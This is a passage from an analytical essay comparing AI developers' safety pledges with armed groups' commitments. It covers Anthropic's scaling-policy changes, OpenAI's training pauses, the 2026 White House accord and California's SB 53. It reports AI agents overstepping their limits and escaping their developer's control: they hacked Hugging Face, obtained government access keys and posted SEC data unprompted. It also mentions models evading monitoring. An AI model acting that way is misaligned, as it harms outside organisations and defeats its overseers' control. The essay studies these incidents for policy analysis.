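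The Future of Life Institute uses its survey to fill gaps in the public record, but the four companies that did not answer it ranked last in the index. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, or reviewers may give lower grades when they have less to read. Both are probably true, and the published grades don't show how much each contributes.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state exactly what would count as fulfilment, fit each company's role and require regular public reports. Standard reports would make companies easier to compare, but the companies would still be writing the evidence themselves, whereas Geneva Call can send inspectors to look for mines. The joint pledge that six companies made to the White House in September 2026 goes further by including independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).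 The deadline for hiring the auditors is 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Audits could be especially useful for checking how companies protect model weights, because an auditor can examine the defences in private and publish only whether they are adequate.

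## What AI developers did when a promise became costly

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI came close to having models that their safeguards could not handle, which is when keeping a commitment to pause starts to require a sacrifice. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. OpenAI had left itself room to loosen its rules, but it halted training at least twice. Anthropic also refused a demand from the US military that year and lost government business as a result.

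### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then rules. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to apply stricter safeguards, grouped into what it called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0 that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about what future models could do.

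Anthropic publicly promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund show how Anthropic widened the exception to this promise. At first it could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers still thought the promise was firm.

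Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy up to May 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause commitment, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception for competitors' conduct, six months between tests instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New weapons threshold, and two thresholds for automated AI research instead of one |
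| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No pause commitment, new risk reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer wording that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Anthropic's trustees may request outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

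Some of the earlier changes made the policy easier to follow. In 2024 Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short during the first year. One was finishing a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be true, but it did not need three more months to make up a three-day delay. Version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that Anthropic first put ASL-3 into effect. Before then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a foreign state.

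By early 2026 Anthropic was close to triggering a harder requirement in its policy. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like.

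Version 3.0 removed that threshold two weeks later. A model reaches the remaining threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic no longer commits to writing an affirmative case at either threshold. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it had found that the policy didn't require an affirmative case for that model. Still, Anthropic rewrote the rule just as it was becoming less confident that the rule did not yet apply to its models.

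### What replaced the pause commitment

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself will keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Stronger measures, including security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards but, as Williams and Freund point out, did not lower any already in place.

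The change also reversed Anthropic's default for responding to competitors. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could reduce it if competitors did less. Now it starts from a lower level and will do more if others do, or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar. If no competitor adopts stronger security, Anthropic can now proceed without announcing and justifying an exception, as the old policy required.

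Anthropic has replaced the pause commitment with risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. In them, it assesses the overall risk from its public models, and from internal models that pose significantly more risk, and explains why it decided to go ahead. Anthropic could therefore report that the risk across the industry was unacceptably high and release its model anyway. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would alarm the public as much as a pause would.

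Outside experts must review a report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the public version. The first condition is demanding, since "highly capable" roughly means able to do the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter to international security. Version 3.2 went somewhat further. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company, may now request a review and must approve the reviewers.

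Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says is not a hard commitment. By April it had met two of the goals, launching ambitious research projects on security and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is much easier than making it succeed, so this is only weak evidence that the goals will push the company as the old thresholds were supposed to. Anthropic replaced the security goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way.

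### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic says the old policy did some of what it was meant to do. It pushed the company to develop filters that block dangerous requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Eleven other companies now have such a framework.

But Anthropic had also expected its thresholds to help it persuade governments and competitors to act. If a model clearly became dangerous, the company would apply its own safeguards and use the test results to make the case to others. The results were ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue that they are clearly safe, but passing doesn't prove that they are dangerous either. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available before such studies could finish.

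No single company could put some of the higher safeguards in place alone, either. The research organisation RAND has described a level of security, SL5, that would stop the most capable state hackers, and judged it "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. A promise to pause until Anthropic reached that level could have meant pausing indefinitely. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

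Anthropic's main argument is that if it stopped and others continued, less careful developers might take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be less safe than if Anthropic had kept going. This may be right, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would overtake it, which every developer is inclined to believe about itself. Anthropic also knew about competitors in 2023. By its own account, it had hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate by the time the thresholds mattered, and they were not.

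Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in a blog post about the change that sufficient regulation did not look likely. Williams and Freund object that if no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic should have pressed harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since become one of the most prominent advocates of an industry-wide slowdown, a position closer to what the company's argument implies.

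### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Critics say that Anthropic let people believe the pause commitment was binding. Karnofsky's description of the new version partly supports them. He called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause its biggest change, conceding that the old version implied them. Others argue that the commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

In Anthropic's defence, it had always said that it would revise the policy, it changed the text openly, and there is no public evidence that it released a model in breach of the old rules before changing them. On that reading, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop without breaking it. But anyone who joined the company or defended it in public because of that promise has still lost the commitment they relied on.

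The case also shows why the penalty for breaking a promise can be a poor guide to the promise's strength. Suppose that a pause would do a company 30 points of harm and an outright breach would do 50 through lost trust. If those were its only choices, the company would pause. But if it can also amend its policy and explain why, with only 10 points of harm, it will do that instead, even if a breach would do 500. It will then pause only if pausing does less than 10 points of harm.

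Williams and Freund's reaction suggests how little a developer can lose by amending a promise. Their first response was "rather negative", and they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would really pause, and they came to prefer an honest revision to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They reasoned that if Anthropic had kept the text and used its exception for competitors, it would have been tempted to argue that each model added little risk, whether or not that was true. This is a good argument for candour. But their earlier doubts also mean that informed observers had limited faith in the promise before Anthropic withdrew it, so the company had less trust to lose.

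They also feared that other companies would follow Anthropic. Three had weakened or abandoned their pause pledges by July 2026, but Anthropic's example cannot fully explain this, because OpenAI had added its own exception for competitors in 2025.

### The Pentagon dispute

In the week that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it also refused a demand from the US Department of Defense to allow any lawful use of its model, Claude. The department had a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic objected to Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. Amodei refused the day before, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons.

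In response, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used against firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation threatened Anthropic's sales to every business that also worked for the military. The Pentagon argued that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, and said it had no plans for either of the disputed uses. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

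Anthropic sued, and in March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that officials had probably punished the company for criticising them in public. In April an appeals court in Washington refused Anthropic's request to suspend a designation made under another law. Neither ruling required the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

Anthropic kept this limit even though its argument for giving up the pause commitment would have applied here too. A competitor was ready to take its place, and the military would probably get a capable model whatever Anthropic did. One difference is how much Anthropic stood to lose by keeping each promise. The contract was small compared with the billions of dollars Anthropic was earning each year. The supply-chain label threatened more, but the company could still train and sell new models. A long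 pause would have put its whole position at risk.

The two promises also differ in how easily Anthropic could reinterpret them. People can tell whether a contract allows fully autonomous weapons without running laboratory tests. The limit applied to models Anthropic already had, and its staff, its customers and the press were watching and would have noticed any retreat. By contrast, Anthropic itself judged whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds.

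However, Anthropic was defending a narrower position than it had once held, because it had gradually reversed an earlier ban on military uses. Claude was already in military use when the dispute began.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google's promise on weapons lasted longer than any of the safety frameworks has so far. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract for the project and published principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

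In February 2025 Google removed both promises. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They argued that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Like Anthropic a year later, Google justified its decision by pointing to what others were doing, though its rivals in this case were mainly countries.

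The pledge was costly from the beginning because it meant turning down military work, and Google kept that part of it for more than six years. Google may have reversed course partly because it had become less worried about losing employees. In 2018 it needed to satisfy employees who could easily find work elsewhere. In 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, which suggests that it was less afraid of losing them. But military demand for AI had also grown, so it is hard to tell whether keeping the pledge meant giving up more revenue or dropping it carried a smaller penalty.

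### OpenAI's framework and its pauses

OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and the current version in April 2025. Under the current rules, the company will not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

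In the 2025 version, OpenAI also added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse than an unconditional exception, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

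The first serious test came in the summer of 2026. During a security evaluation, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' warnings about security months earlier, and that executives had asked for faster testing. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had Critical capability. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets, given only a general instruction. Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack.

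OpenAI acted before its tests had settled the question. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it slowed Astra's development, as its framework required, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security standards. On 18 August, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that some training had stopped too. OpenAI's statement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, linked the company's new safeguards to both the attack and the evidence about Astra.

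Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports a second halt in September, when OpenAI stopped training its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. In one case the agents found keys for accessing government data. In another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. Condon dates the first halt to July, so the pause that ABC reported in August was probably already under way.

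These pauses are the best evidence so far that a leading developer will stop when its safeguards are not ready. OpenAI paused even though the Future of Life Institute had just listed it among the companies that had weakened their pause pledges. Scoring companies on their written policies may therefore be a poor way to predict what they will do.

It is less clear how much the promise itself contributed. By September OpenAI faced a damaging series of incidents, pressure from lawmakers and calls from across the industry for a slowdown. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a law firm also filed a class action over the Hugging Face attack. Even a company without a framework might have stopped training under those conditions. The framework probably mattered most for Astra, because OpenAI slowed that model based on its own test results, before the model had caused any known harm.

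OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. Astra was on the market by November, so the delay was at most a few months. That is a real sacrifice when competitors release new models every few weeks, but it is much smaller than the open-ended pause Anthropic might have faced. OpenAI could improve its monitoring and containment on its own, whereas Anthropic's old policy could have required security that RAND thought no company could achieve alone. Their choices therefore don't show that either company is more faithful to its promises.

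### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September, three days after news of the second pause, six companies signed a new pledge at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump. Duball calls the two-page document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its four points apply to companies that train and release the most capable models.

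1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including the risk that they will hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that someone acts on them.

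The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The pledge is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would monitor it, and promised to appoint someone to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The text requires little that would slow a company down, apart from the outside audits. It contains no danger threshold and no promise to stop. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as designed, and the company could then train a model that those controls were never designed to handle. The pledge also does little about competition, which was Anthropic's and Google's reason for retreating. All six companies could meet every requirement and still race each other, and no Chinese developer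 signed.

Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised them before. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement a start. The text leaves open the possibility that its steps will become law, but Trump promised on the same day not to restrict AI development. A signatory that ignored the pledge would face bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger. The threat of his anger is credible given how the government had treated Anthropic in February, but it depends on what he happens to want.

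### Proposals for shared limits

Two months later, OpenAI's leaders proposed something closer to a joint pause commitment. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the two principles: the limits can rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer may pass each limit only after showing that it has adequate safeguards.

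To set shared limits, companies need a common way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text during the first stage of its training. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight on average (using the geometric average), its perplexity is 8. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 2.08 in this example. Better models have a lower loss, so developers would limit capability by agreeing not to go below a certain loss.

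OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure a week earlier and published the company's own scores. He said this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Because OpenAI cannot take the information back, the disclosure is more credible than a bare statement of support, though it is a small sacrifice compared with staying under a limit.

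Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, shared Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on common measures. But he saw three problems with basing a limit on loss.

The most basic problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on Kaplan's article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

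Developers could also cheat by training a model in a way that makes its loss look worse without making the model weaker, and so stay within the limit while giving up almost nothing. Finally, a limit on the first stage would encourage companies to put more effort into the second, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which models earn rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track models' capabilities after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

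These objections apply to one measure, not to limits in general, and the two companies' positions are now closer to each other than either was to a shared limit in 2023. But neither company has promised to stop at any particular point. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

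Whether such a limit could hold without enforcement depends on what a company gains by breaking it while its rival complies. Suppose that two developers each receive 10 points if both respect the limit and 4 if both ignore it. If only one respects it, that developer gets nothing and its rival gets 8. Each should then respect the limit if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do so, and published loss figures could help build that confidence. But if breaking the limit alone is worth 12, each developer does better by ignoring it whatever the other does. The limit can then hold only if a violator expects a penalty of more than 2 points. OpenAI's leaders and Kaplan have concentrated on how to measure capability. If the gains from breaking a limit are large, they will also need to decide who can impose that penalty.

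### Promises and outcomes

| Promise | Pressure | Outcome | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to pause if safeguards were not ready (2023) | More capable models, competitors that would continue | Withdrawn in February 2026 | Pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead |
| Anthropic, no use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance | Pentagon ultimatum, 2026 | Kept, with loss of government business | Models too unreliable for such weapons |
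| Google, no AI for weapons (2018) | Military demand and international competition | Removed in February 2025 | Democracies should lead in AI |
| OpenAI, safeguards during development of Critical models (2025) | Astra's hacking ability, attack on Hugging Face | Development slowed and training paused, 2026 | Safeguards not yet adequate |
| Six companies, controls and outside audits (2026) | None yet | Too early to tell | Not applicable |

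Four of these promises have become costly, and their makers kept two. Four cases are too few to show how often developers keep their promises under pressure. Even if the four were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share kept would run from about 7% to 93%. They are also not independent, since the same company made two of them and both reached a crisis in the same week.

The count also depends on how one divides up the promises. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment but kept its ASL-3 safeguards, so its policy could count as one withdrawn promise or as one withdrawn and several kept. OpenAI's two halts could count as one case or two. For both, the public has mainly the company's own word that it stopped.

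A larger problem is that outsiders see only some of the cases. Reporters noticed when Google deleted a famous pledge, but a company that quietly decides not to train a risky model may never mention it. Suppose that 40 promises became costly and companies kept 30 of them. If the public learned of a tenth of the kept promises and half of the broken ones, it would know of three kept and five broken. Companies would appear to have kept 38% of these promises when they had kept 75%. Secret breaches would bias the count in the other direction, because a developer that skips a test and tells nobody still appears to have kept its word.

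## Which findings about armed groups carry over to AI developers

No published study appears to compare armed groups' pledges with those of AI developers, so the parallels here are inferences from separate evidence on each. A finding about armed groups carries over only if its cause is also present in a company. Several of the findings were already weak, and applying them to a different kind of organisation makes them weaker.

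### An audience with something to withdraw

Armed groups with a legal political wing were more likely to let the ICRC visit their detainees, probably because they wanted approval from voters and foreign governments. AI developers similarly depend on customers, skilled employees, investors and governments. These audiences can restrain a company, as Google's employees did in 2018, but only if they care about a promise and can tell when the company has broken it.

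Customers may care less about an AI developer's restraint than civilians care about the restraint of an armed group near them. Villagers who feed a group's fighters also walk the paths those fighters mine. People who pay for an AI model benefit when it becomes more capable, while much of the risk falls on outsiders. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July. Hugging Face had to deal with the attack, but most of OpenAI's customers had no practical reason to leave.

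Recognition is a bigger difference between armed groups and AI developers. For an armed group that wants to govern, being treated as a responsible authority is a large part of the reward for signing a Deed. A company already has legal personality, its executives can meet the president without promising anything, and it cannot lose that standing by loosening a safety policy.

A developer can still gain a reputation for caution, and perhaps lighter regulation. Duball describes the September 2026 pledge at the White House as a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump continues to oppose. If the reward for signing is that the government leaves the industry alone, companies receive it before any of them has complied with the pledge.

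### Investors and customers as sponsors

Armed groups abused civilians less when their foreign sponsors cared about human rights, and a single sponsor had more leverage than several. An AI developer's closest counterparts to these sponsors are its investors and largest customers. Their pressure could work if one of them supplied much of the company's money and wanted it to keep its promise of restraint.

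Neither condition is easy to meet. Anthropic, for example, could afford to lose its Pentagon contract. Google can pay for AI research out of its advertising income, much as an armed group with a gold mine can do without a sponsor. Investors also profit from fast releases, so they may gain when a company abandons a pause, whereas a foreign state that funds rebels may be embarrassed by their abuses.

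If courts make developers pay for the damage their models cause, investors will gain a financial reason to want restraint. Duball notes that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But investors would be reacting to the damages they expected the company to pay, whether or not it had made a pledge.

### The cost of pausing while rivals continue

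Promises that require little change are easier to make and keep. Gleditsch and colleagues cite critics of the Ottawa Treaty who point out that most signatories had no landmines in stock when they ratified it. Similarly, half of the companies that signed the White House commitments made no images or sound that they would have had to label. This finding carries over easily because it doesn't depend on anything specific to armed groups.

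The compliance condition, c > w, needs more adjustment. In the landmine game, the loss from restraint (w) is fixed and only one opponent benefits. A developer that pauses has several rivals, and its disadvantage grows as their models improve.

Suppose that each month of a pause costs a developer 2 points in delayed sales, whatever its rivals do. Each rival that continues takes another point from it in the first month, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and so on. If n rivals continue throughout a pause of T months, the total cost is:

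w = 2T + nT(T + 1)/2

The table assumes that breaking the promise would cost the developer 30 points (c = 30).

| Rivals that continue | Cost of a two-month pause | Cost of a four-month pause | Longest pause (in whole months) with c > w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 14 months |
| 1 | 7 | 18 | 5 months |
| 2 | 10 | 28 | 4 months |
| 5 | 19 | 58 | 2 months |

In this example, adding the first rival shortens the longest sustainable pause the most, from 14 months to 5. Going from two rivals to five shortens it only from 4 months to 2. An agreement that leaves out one capable developer could therefore lose most of its value, and no Chinese developer signed the September pledge.

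A developer that expects a pause to exceed its limit has no reason to start one. This fits what happened in 2026, when OpenAI stopped work it could resume after improving its own safeguards, while Anthropic withdrew a promise that might have required it to stop indefinitely. But the numbers are invented, and the two companies differed in other ways.

Restraint can also put an armed group at a greater disadvantage over time, for example when the enemy attacks, but that disadvantage can shrink again after a ceasefire. A developer that pauses keeps falling further behind unless its rivals pause too, because they keep what they have learned.

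### How one company's retreat can spread

The same formula shows how a joint promise can collapse. Suppose six developers promise to pause for three months. Each would lose 6 points by pausing if all the others paused, and 6 more for every rival that continued. Their penalties for breaking the promise are 5, 10, 16, 22, 28 and 34 points.

The developer with a penalty of 5 continues, because pausing would cost it at least 6. That raises the cost for the others to 12, so the developer with a penalty of 10 continues too. The cost then rises to 18, 24, 30 and 36, each time exceeding the next developer's penalty, until nobody pauses. If the lowest penalty had been 7, all six could have kept the promise, as long as each expected the others to keep it.

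*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the related argument that when one laboratory weakens its voluntary standards, its competitors have a market incentive to follow. Four leading developers had weakened their pause pledges by July 2026. They may have been following one another, or each may have independently found that it had more to lose by pausing.

The evidence on how armed groups respond to their opponents is mixed. In the landmine data, groups used mines more when the government they were fighting had joined the treaty, possibly because mines work better against an army that has none. A developer that pauses may likewise make continuing more profitable for its rivals, since its customers will look elsewhere for newer models. However, Jo and Thomson found little sign that either side in a civil war copied the other's treatment of detainees.

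Reciprocity may work better between AI companies than between armed groups, because companies publish their policies and can copy each other's safeguards. Anthropic has promised to try to do this if the cost is similar. However, a company can match only the safeguards it knows about. A rival could also publish an impressive policy and quietly ignore it, leaving the companies that copied it at a disadvantage.

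### Discipline inside a company

The central problem in many armed groups is that leaders cannot control their fighters. Executives at an AI company have less of this problem because they control salaries, computers and access to models. If they decide to stop a training run, their staff can stop it within hours.

The risk is closer to the one in PARECO, the Congolese group whose commanders punished fighters for refusing orders to steal. A well-organised company can carry out a decision to break its promise as efficiently as one to keep it. OpenAI's staff had reportedly warned about security before the Hugging Face attack, and the California attorney general alleges that the company failed to follow its internal policies and put growth ahead of safety. If these accounts are accurate, more obedient staff would not have helped.

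A company therefore needs people who can challenge its leaders. Williams and Freund describe several measures at Anthropic that help staff do this. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the safety policy, and staff can report possible violations through an anonymous channel. Staff with ordinary clearance can also read the full risk reports, parts of which the public cannot see. These measures make it harder for a few executives to hide a breach, but they do not stop the company from changing the policy.

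California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects some employees from retaliation when they report violations or substantial dangers to the state attorney general or federal regulators, according to Latham & Watkins. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An employee who sees a breach but isn't covered may have as little protection as before.

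Developers also face a control problem that armed groups do not. OpenAI's managers did not order the attack on Hugging Face, and no employee carried it out by hand. A company can sincerely promise to contain its experimental models and still fail because the models escape. Staff discipline helps only if staff understand the models well enough to contain them.

### Traces of a broken promise

A model's attack on another organisation's computers, like a mine explosion, can leave evidence with the victim. OpenAI says it realised it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

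Many other breaches would leave no evidence outside the company. If a developer skips a safety test, or continues training after a model becomes too dangerous under the company's own policy, nobody outside is harmed at once, and the records stay on the company's computers. Such a breach is as hard to detect as a hidden stockpile of mines.

Someone also has to decide whether a breach has occurred. An inspector can identify a buried mine without asking its owner, but developers usually design and interpret the tests that show whether a model has passed a threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic believed its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached higher thresholds, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Better monitoring would not fix this if auditors could check only whether the company had followed its own judgement.

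Outsiders can learn more when they have legal powers. OpenAI told the California attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the attorney general accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes the overall picture, and a spokesperson said that it had engaged constructively with the office and that the attorney general's lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

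The outside audits promised in September could work more like Geneva Call's inspections. However, the companies will hire the auditors, who may worry about losing a client. Anthropic has also argued that no well-established organisations can carry out broader reviews of its risk reports. Williams and Freund reply that a developer could help create such organisations by committing to use them.

### Rewriting a promise under California's law

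The finding that armed groups' pledges stayed in force does not carry over to AI developers. Armed groups cannot rewrite the landmine Deed, and none had withdrawn from it by 2009, but developers often revise their own safety frameworks. For the same reason, evidence that the Deed reduced mine use is only weak evidence that promises work when the people who made them can change them.

Legislators can impose a new legal duty on a company, which may be the most useful difference between AI developers and armed groups. Armed groups already have duties under humanitarian law, but a state at war with a group often cannot enforce them. A developer has offices, bank accounts and customers within a government's reach.

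According to Mayer Brown (2025), SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must write and publish a safety framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

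However, according to the California State Assembly, the law prescribes no particular safety standards and requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer does not have to promise a pause. If its framework includes such a promise, the developer has to honour it only until it publishes a weaker framework.

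Fining companies for breaches and requiring them to publish a justification for amendments deters breaches without making amendments much harder. The company in the earlier example would lose 30 points by pausing, 50 by breaking its promise and 10 by amending it. A fine might raise the loss from a breach to 60, and the duty to publish a justification might raise the loss from an amendment to 12. The company would still amend. It might also promise less from the beginning, because the state could enforce every precise commitment in its framework.

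A company can also separate its legal duties from its broader promises. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Changing the voluntary policy therefore does not necessarily change the document that the law covers. Outsiders have to compare both, and developers may redact parts of the statutory document to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers to describe and justify these redactions and keep the full text for five years.

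### Enforcement in California in 2026

An early test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in breach of its own safety commitments. Such a breach would have carried no fine before SB 53, but a violation could now expose the company to millions of dollars in fines (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

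California requires AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face even though, in the state's view, it fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, explains that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. This duty would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the company would gain more from it than from making the same promise alone. OpenAI had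 also just suffered such an incident, and supporting a narrow rule may have helped it avoid a broader one.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring. If the court agrees, a company's published assurances could have legal consequences even without an AI-specific law. That would add to c, but probably more for statements about current practices than for promises about a future pause.

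Days earlier, four non-profit organisations had filed a separate case, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They ask a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which they hold responsible for a series of incidents involving AI agents. Neither case has established that any company broke the law, and both concern conduct that had already harmed or affected outsiders. A developer that quietly weakened its plans for future models would be harder to sue in this way.

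### New York and the European Union

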